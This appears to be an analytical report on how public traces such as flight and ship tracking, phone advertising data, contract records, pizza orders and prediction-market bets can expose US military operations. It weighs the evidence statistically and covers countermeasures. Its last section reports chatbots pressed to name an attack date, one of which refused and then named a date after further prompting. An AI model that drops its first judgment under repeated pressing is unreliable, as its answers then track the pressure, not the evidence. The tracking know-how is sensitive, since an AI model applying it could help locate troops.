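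Seven other B-2s were meanwhile flying east across the Atlantic. The Aviationist (2025) reproduces a post by a tracker who picked them up by radio over the Strait of Gibraltar, on their way home from bombing Iran. PBS (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters the bombers had gone in and out "without the world knowing at all". Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, confirmed that the westbound flights were decoys. The flight-tracking site ItaMilRadar (2025) reached the same view afterwards, and thought the ruse was meant to fool open-source observers as well as Iranian intelligence.

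The trackers correctly reported that eight bombers flew west, but observers drew the wrong conclusion about why. They were right that the United States was preparing for a possible strike, and the decoys probably made an attack look more likely. But the decoys hid its direction and timing, because bombers on their way to Guam suggested that Iran had at least another day. Tankers strung across the Pacific helped make the false raid convincing, since tankers were known to precede real ones: Purple Dragon had found in the 1960s that they gave away American raids in Vietnam.

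It is much less certain that the decoys fooled Iran. The public record shows that trackers, journalists and outside experts misread the flights, but it doesn't show what Iranian commanders believed or whether they moved anything in response. The operation might have succeeded without the decoys, because the real strike force had fighter escorts and stealth, and Israel had spent the previous week bombing Iran's air defences.

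Decoys tie up aircraft and can worry people who had no say in their use. If the published counts are right, the two groups together used fifteen of the Air Force's nineteen B-2s. One decoy bomber had to divert to Honolulu and got stuck there, according to TWZ's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii*. After the strike, the Office of the Governor of Guam announced that no B-2s were coming and noted that federal officials had acted without local input. Isla Public Media's *No B-2 Bombers on Guam, but Pentagon decoy mission sparks local concerns* (2025) reports that the episode renewed residents' worries about the island's vulnerability.

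### Ship broadcasts and port notices

Ships have a similar system, the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International safety rules require large merchant ships to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to prevent collisions. Warships are exempt, but they often transmit in crowded waters. Navies also announce port visits, partly for sailors' families and partly because the visits are diplomatic gestures.

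A notional GAO scenario shows how these traces can combine to expose an aircraft carrier. A news article announces the carrier's deployment and mentions the size of its crew, its capabilities and its new commercial Wi-Fi. Navy press releases confirm when it reaches and leaves scheduled ports. An adversary combines this information with tracking data to project the carrier's route, then attacks the ship with drones or sabotages it in port.

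The attack is imaginary, but GAO's investigators found many of the details it would require. Online forums had real-time tracking information, and marine tracking websites listed coordinates. Relatives of deployed sailors had posted photographs of port visits in support groups. The carrier's own public affairs team had used a private social media group to share sailors' promotions, with ranks and photographs, and the composition of the squadrons aboard. Pentagon intelligence and security officials called GAO's scenarios realistic and plausible. GAO did not test how accurately anyone could have projected the route.

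Companies already sell this kind of analysis. In *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (2026), data security researcher Justin Sherman describes MizarVision, a Chinese firm that uses AI to filter Western and Chinese data about American bases, ships and aircraft. The firm boasted that it had identified the refuelling patterns of US carrier groups before the Iran war of 2026. This claim is marketing, so it is better evidence that buyers want the service than that it works.

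A carrier's supply ships will meet it whether it left port for a training cruise, a test after repairs or a deployment planned years earlier, so the meeting doesn't reveal why it sailed. Ship-tracking broadcasts can also be false. In June 2021, public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa.

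Switching AIS off makes collisions more likely in busy straits. Announcing a port visit after the ship has left is safer, but families and local businesses get less notice, and anyone on the quay can still see a carrier. The easiest fix is for the Navy to edit its own posts, for example by celebrating a sailor's promotion without listing the squadrons on the ship.

### Phone-location data

People who install a free weather or dating app often let it read their location. When the app auctions advertising space, it may share that location, along with other details about the user, with many potential advertisers. Data brokers collect these records and sell them. Apple and Google assign each phone an advertising identifier, a unique number that lets brokers join records from different apps into one trail. The data are mostly sold rather than published, although brokers give away large free samples.

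The best-known early case involved the fitness app Strava. Sherman (2025) told the Senate in *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* that, around 2018, researchers used the app's public map of logged exercise to follow what appeared to be American soldiers jogging around forward bases in Afghanistan. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote in a letter with 13 other lawmakers that a contractor had already shown special operations commanders in 2016 that commercial data could connect phones from their home bases with an abandoned cement factory in Syria. American and allied forces were reportedly using the factory as a staging area.

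In 2024, as Wyden also recounts, a consortium of journalists repeated the exercise in Europe, using a free sample of 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. The sample covered at least 11 military sites in Germany, and the journalists traced 12,313 devices that had apparently been inside or close to one of them. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes another set of free samples, which included 9,600 points from 543 devices inside NATO's headquarters in Brussels. The journalists used samples like these to identify the home addresses of five current or former EU staff.

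It is easy to read too much into these counts. A device near a barracks may belong to a cook, a delivery driver or a neighbour, and a cluster of phones in a remote place may belong to a construction crew. The Syrian demonstration was more convincing because it followed the same phones from bases with a known purpose.

The usual countermeasure is to disable the advertising identifier. *Exclusive-US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (Satter, 2026) reports that the Army had done this by default on its mobile devices since at least February 2026. The Air Force told Wyden that it had disabled tracking and advertising identifiers on its Windows and Android devices between 23 and 27 July. Disabling them costs almost nothing, so the delay is hard to excuse. Zach Edwards, who co-founded a privacy company, told Satter that the change should keep military devices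 out of many bulk sales, but that apps could still expose people in more complicated ways.

Wyden and Harrigan (2026) noted in September that data from military sites was still on sale and suggested three possible reasons. Some parts of the military may not have fully disabled the identifier, or may have done so only recently. Brokers may be able to link records without it. Or the data may come entirely from personal phones, which the new settings don't cover. They asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out by searching location data that federal agencies had already bought. In October, *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies* (Latchem and Neal, 2026) reported that a separate inspector general's audit had found that the Pentagon had not checked whether its phone companies adequately protected data that could reveal where troops were.

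Banning personal phones would go further, but troops would lose their main link with their families. Satter notes that commanders were considering making some personnel in the Middle East hand over their phones, mainly because videos they posted might be helping Iran choose targets.

### Tracking American forces during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American forces around the region. In written answers to Congress that April, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, acknowledged "multiple threat reports concerning adversary exploitation of commercial location data to target or surveil" its personnel (CENTCOM, 2026). Senator Wyden and other lawmakers called this the first official confirmation that adversaries were using such data to target American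 troops in an active war zone.

The lawmakers' wording is somewhat stronger than CENTCOM's. CENTCOM did not name a country. A threat report is an assessment or a warning, and "target or surveil" can mean anything from watching a hotel to aiming a missile at it.

The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) added evidence in July, some of it about a different technique. Phone networks use an old signalling system called SS7 to find customers who are roaming abroad, and someone with access to it can request a particular phone's approximate location. Data from the Mobile Surveillance Monitor, a research project, showed that networks in the region blocked waves of such requests before and during the first days of the war. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance, linked some of the requests to an Iranian mobile operator. Better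 control of data brokers would not have stopped these requests, because they abused access to phone networks.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| CENTCOM received reports that adversaries were exploiting commercial location data | CENTCOM's written answer to Congress | Firm |
| Iran was one of those adversaries | Sherman infers it from who was fighting; an unnamed US official told the Financial Times that actors linked to Iran had used advertising data in Iraqi Kurdistan | Likely |
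| Someone using an Iranian operator tried to locate specific phones through SS7 | Network data that Miller reviewed | Fairly good for the attempts, but networks blocked the ones in the data |
| Commercial location data guided a strike that hurt Americans | None in public; a US official denied that data tracking played a significant role in attacks | Unproven |

The last claim may never be proven, because several sources can point to the same building. Experts told the Financial Times that Iran could also have used human spotters, as well as hotel reviews and Facebook posts that some personnel wrote while deployed. The official's denial doesn't settle the question, because the military has an interest in playing down a weakness it was slow to fix.

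CENTCOM's answers also show that a simple "yes" can mislead. When asked whether the advertising identifier was disabled on government phones in the region, CENTCOM said yes for personalised advertising, but added that another setting, Ad Targeting Information, was still enabled and that users could change it.

### Procurement and contract records

Governments publish what they buy so that firms can compete and the public can check for waste and corruption. The records identify the supplier and the agency and usually give the amount, the dates and a short description. Someone has to pay for an operation's food, fuel, beds, translators and transport.

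During the war an Iranian missile hit the Crowne Plaza hotel in Manama, the capital of Bahrain, where the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters. The Financial Times found that the hotel had received several Defense Department contracts for lodging, laundry and other services, all listed in a public spending database. Iran may have used the database to find the hotel, but no public evidence shows that it did, and other traces could have led it there. The military also books hotels for conferences, visiting inspectors and ordinary crew changes, so a list of hotels with contracts would include many with no troops in them.

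Contracts also reveal equipment. GAO reports that in November 2024 a US Special Operations Command team examined public information on the production of helicopter technology, which an adversary could use to work out what the equipment can do. The Army has a team that looks for similar risks in supply-chain information.

Contracting officers can write vaguer descriptions, buy through one large standing contract that covers many places, or publish the records later. The Pentagon already delays most of its entries in the federal contract database by 90 days, although it announces large awards daily. All three measures make it harder for rival bidders, reporters and auditors to notice an inflated price. The delay is the easiest to defend because the full record eventually appears. It works well for a raid that ends within 90 days, but poorly for a hotel that houses troops all year.

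### What GAO found inside the Pentagon

From May 2024 to October 2025, GAO's auditors examined whether anyone in the Defense Department was managing these risks. Besides the carrier scenario, they imagined one in which adversaries learned about equipment from leaked training material and another in which adversaries followed a senior officer to a conference.

For another scenario, about personnel and their families, GAO's investigators found a military press release that named and pictured a service member who had completed urban sniper training. They used an identifier in the release to find photographs of the person's family and a date of birth. The service member's contact details, rank and unit were for sale on the dark web. In GAO's hypothetical, an adversary uses these details to threaten the family and extract military information. Officials told GAO that adversaries had in fact targeted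 relatives during deployments. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that service members assigned to units in the Middle East received threatening messages during the Iran war.

Nobody at headquarters had taken charge of the problem. Of five offices under the Secretary of Defense, three had issued relevant but narrow policies and two had issued none. An official responsible for keeping missions running did not see how digital footprints could make a mission fail, and referred GAO to the chief information officer's staff, where another official referred GAO to the intelligence and security office. In practice, this left the matter to the commanders of individual units, such as a ship about to sail.

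GAO then examined ten components, including the five armed services, several commands and three agencies. Nine of the ten did not train staff consistently across all relevant security areas. Two-thirds of the training documents GAO reviewed mentioned digital footprints, but 19 of those 24 were about OPSEC, and none dealt with insiders who leak or with protecting weapons technology. US Cyber Command could not produce evidence of any such training.

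Eight of the ten had not assessed all four areas that Pentagon rules require: protecting forces, insider threats, keeping missions running, and OPSEC.

| Component | Assessments that GAO could confirm |
|---|---|
| Marine Corps; Special Operations Command | All four areas |
| Army; Air Force; Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | OPSEC only |
| Cyber Command; Defense Intelligence Agency; National Security Agency | None, because they could not show that they had done them |
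| Navy; Space Force | None; both cited a lack of resources |

GAO made twelve recommendations. It recommended that the Pentagon's senior security committee review policy, improve cooperation between offices and check training, and that Cyber Command train its staff. The other eight recommendations are for the eight components in the lower three rows of the table to complete their missing assessments.

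The Defense Department agreed with eleven of the recommendations and partly with the twelfth, which called for a policy review. It replied that it has limited authority over what people do off duty, on their own devices, with their own information. GAO answered that an adversary doesn't care who released a fact, and that officials had not asked the department's own lawyers what those limits were. The Pentagon is right that it can't control what holiday photographs a spouse posts, but its own press releases, which it controls completely, supplied useful information in both the sniper and the carrier scenarios.

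In May 2026, seven months after publishing its audit, GAO still listed all twelve recommendations as open. It had not confirmed any as complete, though some work may have been under way. The audit mostly counted policies, courses and assessments, and it credited a training document that discussed a term such as "social media" in the right context. A component could satisfy all twelve recommendations without becoming any harder to track, so the Pentagon would also need to measure what an outsider can still find.

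### The Pentagon pizza claim

According to a popular theory, orders at pizzerias near the Pentagon surge before military action. The idea is sensible, since staff preparing an operation work late and need to eat. Modern Diplomacy's *The “Pentagon Pizza Index” as a Case Study in Low‑Tech OSINT* (2025) discusses the theory as a teaching example.

The story began with Frank Meeks, who ran Domino's franchises in Washington. He told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1990 that the CIA had placed a record number of pizza orders in one night on 1 August, according to Wikipedia's *Pentagon pizza theory*. Iraq invaded Kuwait at about 2 a.m. local time on 2 August, which was around 7 p.m. on 1 August in Washington. Late-night orders may therefore have been a reaction to the invasion, in which case they could not have warned of it.

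The modern version uses weaker data. Meeks knew which building each pizza went to, whereas the social media account Pentagon Pizza Report tracks how busy shops look on online maps. The food blog Spatula Desserts points out that this figure comes from the phones of people inside the shop. A hundred pizzas delivered to the Pentagon might therefore barely register, while a local football team celebrating a win in the shop would show up.

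The account became famous in June 2025, when it reported a spike shortly before Israel attacked Iran, according to The New Arab's *What is the Pentagon Pizza Meter*. Judging a success like this requires knowing how often the shops are busy when nothing happens. Suppose someone watches five shops, and each is unusually busy on 5 percent of evenings, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unusually busy on a given evening is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, so there would be an alarm on about 83 evenings a year.

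If there are six surprise operations a year and, on a generous assumption, a spike comes before every one, there would be 6 true alarms and about 81 false ones, so only about 7 percent of alarms would be correct. If pizza had no connection with war, a spike would still come before one or two of the six operations by chance. The one hit in June 2025 is therefore consistent with either a real connection or chance.

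These numbers are invented, and real shops are not independent, since a big match fills all of them at once. A fair test would fix the shops, the threshold for a spike, the list of events and the time allowed between spike and event before collecting any data, then count every alarm and every miss. Even if the theory passed, a spike would show only that people near the Pentagon were buying pizza late, which could also happen when budget deadlines or snowstorms keep officials at work.

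### Silence, delay, noise and decoys

Countermeasures against these traces fall into four types. We Got This Covered's *Pentagon and pizza* reports that Hegseth suggested one of them, ordering a lot of pizza on random nights to confuse the trackers.

| Countermeasure | Example | What it can hide | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Switching off a transponder; collecting phones | Where a unit is now | Collision risk; troops lose contact with home | The change from normal is visible |
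| Delay | Announcing a port visit afterwards; publishing contracts 90 days late | Present positions and immediate plans | The public learns later | Routines stay the same, so old data remain useful |
| Added noise | Ordering pizza on random nights | Which of many signals is real | Wasted effort, and less reliable records for everyone | Another kind of trace separates real from false |
| Decoy | The westbound B-2s | Direction and timing | Aircraft, crews and public trust | One trace contradicts the story, or observers have seen the trick before |

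Going silent is the most natural way to hide an operation and the easiest to get wrong. How much silence reveals depends on how much more often it occurs before an operation than on an ordinary day. Suppose a squadron's tankers vanish from tracking websites on 80 percent of the days before a raid but on only 2 percent of other days. A silent day then multiplies the odds of a raid by 40, so an observer who had put the chance at 1 percent should raise it to about 29 percent. But if the crews also switch off their transponders on 60 percent of ordinary days, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the estimate rises to just 1.3 percent.

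A unit that wants to use silence therefore has to go silent on ordinary days too, and accept the loss of safety or convenience each time. Phones can also be tracked until they are handed in. Employees of Germany's domestic intelligence agency must hand in their phones when they arrive at work, but The Record reports that commercial data showed many location points in the car park and at the entrances. The rule kept phones out of the offices, but those points still gave a good indication of who worked there.

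Delaying publication works best for information that soon loses its value. A contract notice that appears three months after a raid does little harm, because the enemy can no longer use the date. Delay is less effective for a soldier's home address or a general's usual route to work, which stay useful for years. Many of the location samples that journalists obtained were months old, and they still led to people's homes.

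Noise and decoys are harder to maintain when one reader can compare many traces. If an officer orders fifty pizzas on a quiet night, pizza orders spike, but the car parks stay half empty and no tankers move. The B-2 decoys were convincing because the bombers, tankers, refuelling notice and radio calls all supported the same story. A language model that compares several kinds of record should make inconsistent decoys easier to spot. It may also be more easily misled by a consistent decoy, because it has no source inside Whiteman to contradict the public traces.

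A decoy also changes how observers interpret later flights. After June 2025, observers who see B-2s flying west have to consider that the real attack may be going east. This makes another Pacific decoy less useful, but it also gives some cover to a real deployment there, because observers may dismiss it as a trick.

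## What bets and trades reveal before an operation

Flight signals and contract notices are by-products of an operation's physical activity. A bet can also reveal what someone inside the operation knows. If a soldier who has read the plan bets on a raid, the bet is a leak, and an observer who interprets it correctly makes the information public without meeting the soldier. Switching off transponders and collecting phones won't prevent such leaks.

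### How a purchase moves a price

A prediction market is an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of contracts, which typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 17 cents therefore suggests that traders put the chance at roughly 17 percent. Polymarket's international site settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger where anyone can see the size, time and price of every trade and the wallet, or account, that made it, but not who owns the wallet.

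Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an air strike happens by Friday trades at 10 cents. Sellers are offering 10,000 contracts each at 10, 15 and 25 cents, and the next offer is at 30 cents. A trader in a hurry buys all 30,000 for $5,000 and will collect $30,000 if the strike happens. The cheapest remaining contract now costs 30 cents, so the apparent chance of a strike has tripled. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the non-profit research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, lists such jumps as a possible sign of inside knowledge, because professional traders usually buy slowly to keep the price down.

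An observer should judge a purchase like this by how often similar purchases happen when no strike follows, rather than by the new price. The same is true of tankers that vanish from tracking sites. If such purchases come before half of all real strikes and on 5 percent of other occasions, one of them raises the chance of a strike from 10 percent to about 53 percent. If hopeful gamblers make them on 20 percent of other occasions, the chance rises only to about 22 percent.

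Share and oil prices also move before wars, but for many reasons at once, whereas a betting contract specifies the event and the deadline. Winning bets pay more when the deadline is narrow. In a sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found an average price of 10 cents for contracts on a single day and 43 cents for those covering more than a week. A winning $1,000 bet would earn $9,000 at the first price and about $1,325 at the second. An insider who knows the date therefore earns most by betting on the exact day, which is also the bet that reveals most about the operation.

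### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

American forces seized Venezuelan President Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, created and funded a Polymarket account around 26 December (Bloomberg Law, *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro*, 2026). He allegedly made thirteen trades between 27 December and 2 January, on questions such as whether US forces would be in Venezuela by 31 January, and gained about $409,881. His indictment, unsealed on 23 April, was the first federal one for insider trading on a prediction market, according to Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

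The charges against Van Dyke include unlawful use and theft of confidential government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud (Washington Examiner, *Judge sets trial date for soldier accused of profiting $400,000*). He pleaded not guilty, and Van Voris (2026) reported in August that his lawyers had asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the alleged bets were not a crime.

If the allegations are true, Van Dyke's trades put a vague hint of a classified plan on a public ledger up to a week before the raid. The contract on US forces ran to the end of January, so even an observer who guessed that the buyer was an insider would not have known the day of the raid.

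### The attacks on Iran

In June 2025, while amateur trackers followed decoy B-2s westward, a few people on Polymarket were betting on an imminent strike. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* counts 19 long-shot bets on contracts for a US strike by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday. The bets came from eight wallets, which together made $1.8 million. The paper also describes a user called "Skoobidoobnj", who first bet about $1,000 some ten hours before the attack, then raised the total in steps to nearly $9,000.

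These bettors may have known the plan, or the decoys may have fooled them. The contracts depended only on the date, so a bettor who believed the decoys could have bought the Sunday or Monday contract and won when the real strike came on Saturday.

More money was at stake when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new wallets that together earned about $1.2 million on a contract that paid out if the US struck by that date, buying at prices as low as 10 cents. One wallet, "Magamyman", made about $553,000. It first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17 percent chance of a strike.

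Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, which studies the harm weapons do to civilians, examined the timing of trades across these markets with Pan Jie. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (2026) found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, large sums flowed into bets on imminent attacks. The strikes began at 06:15. The timing doesn't show how many people knew about the strikes in advance, since one informed purchase can lead many others to buy. Some of the attacking aircraft were probably already in the air by then, so people near their bases may have had clues that an attack was coming.

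CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* describes the most suspicious pattern, which Bubblemaps, a small data firm in Paris, found in nine connected accounts. They had bet almost exclusively on American military operations and won 98 percent of the time. According to IBTimes UK's *Insider Trading?*, the firm traced the profits to several cryptocurrency exchanges, but this did not reveal who owned the accounts. If one person ran all nine, their wins form a single remarkable record.

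### The wallet studies

Individual cases cannot show how common such betting is. For its April report, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined all 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It counted a bet as a long shot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. At those prices, bets should win at most 35 percent of the time. Long shots won 14 percent of the time across the site and 52 percent of the time on military and defence markets.

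*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), which the Anti-Corruption Data Collective published in August, covers 78,496 long shots and the 12,355 wallets that placed them. According to Nieberg's *Gamblers have made $8 million on Polymarket betting on military operations* (2026), the Collective picked out wallets that had bet in fewer than 100 markets and on no more than two topics, and had won more than 75 percent of their long shots. It found 556 and named them "Orcas" because killer whales hunt selectively. The 152 Orcas that bet on military markets staked $2 million on military long shots, won 97.2 percent of the time and made $8 million, or about $52,500 per wallet. Half of all the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account.

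Mitts and Ofir searched more widely, covering two years of trading to February 2026. They scored each combination of wallet and market on bet size relative to other people's bets, bet size relative to the trader's own bets, profitability, timing, and how consistently the trader backed one side. They flagged 210,718 combinations, with a win rate of 69.9 percent and an estimated $143 million in unusual profit.

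### How much could be chance

The win rates look overwhelming, but most of them partly reflect how the researchers chose the bets.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Win rate | What could raise it without inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective, April | Every long shot on military markets | 52% | Many bets can win on the same strike |
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective, August | Specialised wallets that won over 75% of their long shots | 97.2% | The rule excludes less successful wallets |
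| Mitts and Ofir | Trades that scored highly on five signals | 69.9% | Profitability is one of the signals |
| Bubblemaps, for CBS News | Nine connected accounts | 98% | The firm was searching for suspicious clusters |

Selecting winners after the event makes lucky bettors look informed. Suppose 10,000 wallets each place three independent bets priced at 10 cents, each with a 10 percent chance of winning. About ten wallets will win all three by chance, and an investigator who searches for perfect records will find them. Perfect records are even more common among wallets that bet only once. If each of the 12,355 wallets in the August study had placed one long shot, and 14 percent had won, as in the earlier study, about 1,730 would have had perfect records. The wallets placed six on average, so the real figure should be lower, but the example shows why a list of 556 successful wallets proves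 little by itself.

Elections provide a rough baseline because no small group knows the result beforehand. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 11 percent of wallets placing long-shot bets on elections and approval ratings had won at least 90 percent of them. For decisions made by institutions such as armies and central banks, the share was 18 percent. If luck and skill explain the first figure, they would also explain about 11 of every 18 highly successful wallets in the second group. The other 7 would be suspicious, but most of the group would be innocent.

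The 52 percent figure is harder to dismiss because it includes the losing bets. But the 19 long shots of June 2025 all won because of one attack, so they are closer to one observation than to 19. Traders may also have underestimated the chance of war in a violent period, much as they underestimated Donald Trump's chances in 2024.

Looking back from an attack can also make lucky bets look informed. Betting markets on military events close early when the event happens, and every recent bet that it would happen then wins, whoever placed it. This may help explain why winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before these markets closed. As with the pizza spikes, a fair test would also count the bursts of betting on nights when nothing happened. The surge before the Iran war needs the same comparison.

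### Good forecasters and copycats

Some winners are just good at reading open sources. In a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls his analysis with Ofir "just a statistical screen". Traders who built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 election also knew something that others didn't. Mitts and Ofir compared their flagged trades with randomly rearranged ones and found a win rate more than 60 standard deviations above chance. Pure luck is therefore an implausible explanation for the group as a whole, but skilled forecasters also beat chance.

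Traders who copy other people's bets add more false suspects. NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"* reports that an Orca bet on American action hours before the June 2025 strikes, and that an automated wallet then bet $200,000 and a large trader $100,000 on the same outcome. The followers may have known only what the first wallet did. Task & Purpose's *Military insiders may be betting on operations more than previously known* describes an "explosion of tools", some using AI, that direct customers to likely profitable bets.

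Copying also makes a leak easier to notice. A foreign intelligence officer might overlook a $5,000 purchase but notice $300,000 in purchases that copy it. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Collective, thinks it would be naive to assume that foreign agencies aren't watching. That is reasonable, though no public evidence shows that Iran acted on a bet. A government could also place a bet as a decoy far more cheaply than it could fly B-2s across the Pacific, and copycats would make that bet easier to notice too.

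The Van Dyke case shows how much the choice of method matters. Nechepurenko reviews two methods used by Gomez-Cram and colleagues. Their skill test replays an account's trades 10,000 times with the direction of each bet randomised, and checks whether the real profit beats nearly all the simulated profits. It needs a long trading history, and it classed three suspicious Maduro accounts as lucky. Their second method flags accounts that open within a week before an event, trade only on that event, make at least $1,000 and then stop. It caught all three, including one whose profit matched the indictment to the dollar. But the researchers had studied those accounts before applying the rule more widely, so this was not an independent test. The Orca rule missed Van Dyke, who built up his position more slowly.

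The second method flagged 1,950 accounts, and nobody has published how many are innocent. Nechepurenko points out that the pattern also fits curious newcomers who bet once on a famous event, people collecting promotional bonuses, and traders who use a fresh account each time for privacy.

Another approach is to score the market instead of the account. Nechepurenko's *information leakage score* measures how much of the eventual price movement came before the news:

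score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price)

A contract that opens at 10 cents, reaches 40 cents just before the news and pays $1 scores 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or about 33 percent. A high score shows that traders anticipated the event, but either a leak or good public analysis could explain it. The method also requires, among other things, a reliable time for the first public report. Nechepurenko tried to score eighteen contracts on the 2026 Iran conflict, and only one met all the requirements.

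### What would identify an insider

Losing bets can help distinguish forecasters from insiders. Forecasters who expect a war but don't know the date are likely to lose several times before they win. Insiders are likely to avoid the wrong dates, unless commanders postpone the operation. Hammerhead Intelligence, a newsletter, describes a trader called Vivaldi007 who lost bets on one deadline after another until the February attack brought a total profit of $385,000. According to CTech, one account that Bubblemaps flagged also lost on an earlier date before making more than $174,000, so its owner may have been guessing or may have known of a plan that was delayed.

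Whether a trader sells early is another clue. An uncertain trader who bought at 10 cents will often sell at 90 in case the bet fails at the last minute, while someone who knows the outcome can wait for the full dollar. Four of the eight successful wallets in June 2025 sold almost nothing. Careless gamblers also hold on, so this clue is useful only alongside other evidence.

Researchers could test repeat winners by listing the suspicious wallets now and tracking their results in future operations, including bets on false alarms and quiet weeks without a bet. This wouldn't catch someone who bets once and disappears. In that case, investigators need to know who owned the wallet, what that person had been told, and when. Someone who forecast the operation should be able to show dated notes and public sources that support the bet. Mitts considers Van Dyke's case exceptional because Van Dyke used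 a personal email address and was easy to trace.

### The case for informed traders

The main argument for prediction markets is that they pay people to find things out and then share the result as a price. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Todd Haugh and two other business-law professors, cites a University of Iowa market that predicted the 1988 presidential vote to within 0.2 percentage points with fewer than 200 traders. The post also defends a man who got better information than other traders by listening to rehearsals outside the Super Bowl and timing the national anthem with a stopwatch. He reportedly won more than $50,000 betting on its length.

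Haugh and colleagues would ban rigging the event and trading on information obtained in confidence, but allow trading on lawful research. An OSINT analyst could therefore bet on a war after studying tanker movements. This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but it doesn't settle whether the contract should exist. An accurate warning of an air strike could help a shipping company or a family in Tehran, but it could also help the air defences. Accurate election forecasts are nearly all benefit, whereas an accurate forecast of a secret operation can do harm even if every trader behaved lawfully.

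### Rules and their weak points

Platforms can watch for suspicious trades. Polymarket says it has referred nearly 100 wallets to law enforcement, according to 杨 in *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元* ("Abnormal trades on Iran-war prediction markets total $45 million"). The Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ* reports that they included dozens of the accounts the Collective later identified. But one person can split a bet between many wallets, and an investigation begins only after the trade is visible. Suspending a contract immediately shows everyone that the bet looked informed. The Collective recommends withholding suspicious winnings until the owner proves their identity. This avoids that problem and could deter insiders from betting.

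Existing law applies to some officials, though lawyers disagree about how far. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, says its Rule 180.1 forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty. Haugh and colleagues think the rule covers an officer who bets on classified plans. Mitts and Ofir agree that it could, but want the CFTC to confirm this in a new rule. They also see a difficulty with wire fraud charges, because the information must have had commercial value to its owner, and a plan to capture a president may have none for the Army.

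Employers have added their own bans. The Senate forbids members and staff from trading on prediction markets, according to 杨. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on using inside information for such bets covers unclassified as well as classified information. Otherwise, a soldier could use an unclassified leave calendar to place a bet. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, a bill before Congress, would prohibit elected officials, political appointees and government staff from trading on nonpublic information. None of these rules would apply to an Israeli officer betting on a joint operation. Israel has brought its own charges, and one accused airman claimed that the entire Israeli air force was gambling, according to Nieberg.

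Banning contracts on military action would remove the most direct signal. Kalshi, Polymarket's regulated American rival, already refuses to list war markets, according to Quartz. Another bill, the BETS OFF Act, would ban wagers on war, terrorism, assassination and other government actions, and in August the Collective was still urging Congress to pass such a ban. The CFTC published draft rules for prediction markets in June, and in November, after an order from the regulator, Kalshi paused contracts on what President Trump would say. A ban on war contracts would also shut out lawful forecasters, and insiders could move to foreign sites or to related contracts, such as whether a leader will leave office. Those substitutes would usually reveal less about the date, so the ban would still help the people carrying out the operation.

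Delaying the publication of trades works poorly here. Polymarket's ledger is public by design, so a delay would mean changing how the site settles trades. An exchange with private records could make copying harder by hiding the size of a purchase and the account behind it. But everyone would still see the price jump from 10 cents to 30, and people couldn't trade if the exchange hid the price too. A delay would also hinder the journalists and researchers who found most of the suspicious wallets, since they relied on the same public records as the copycats.

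## Measuring what a model can infer from the public record

A chatbot that names the correct date of an air strike may have deduced it from public facts, remembered it, or guessed. An owner who wants to know how much the public record reveals has to distinguish between these explanations, which a single correct answer cannot do.

### Four chatbots and nine days

On 25 February 2026 The Jerusalem Post published an exercise in which it asked four chatbots to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and then pressed each to narrow its answer. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the day xAI's Grok had named, and within minutes people were saying online that Grok had predicted the war.

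| Chatbot | First answer | Answer after more prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to name a date | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic events that could trigger a strike | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |
| Grok | 28 February, depending on talks in Geneva | 28 February, if the talks failed |
| ChatGPT | 1 March, with a risk until 6 March | 3 March |

Between them, the chatbots named every day from 28 February to 8 March except 2 March. An attack on any of those eight days would have let someone claim that AI predicted it. Even if four chatbots each picked one of the nine days at random, at least one would be right about 38 percent of the time (1 − (8/9)⁴).

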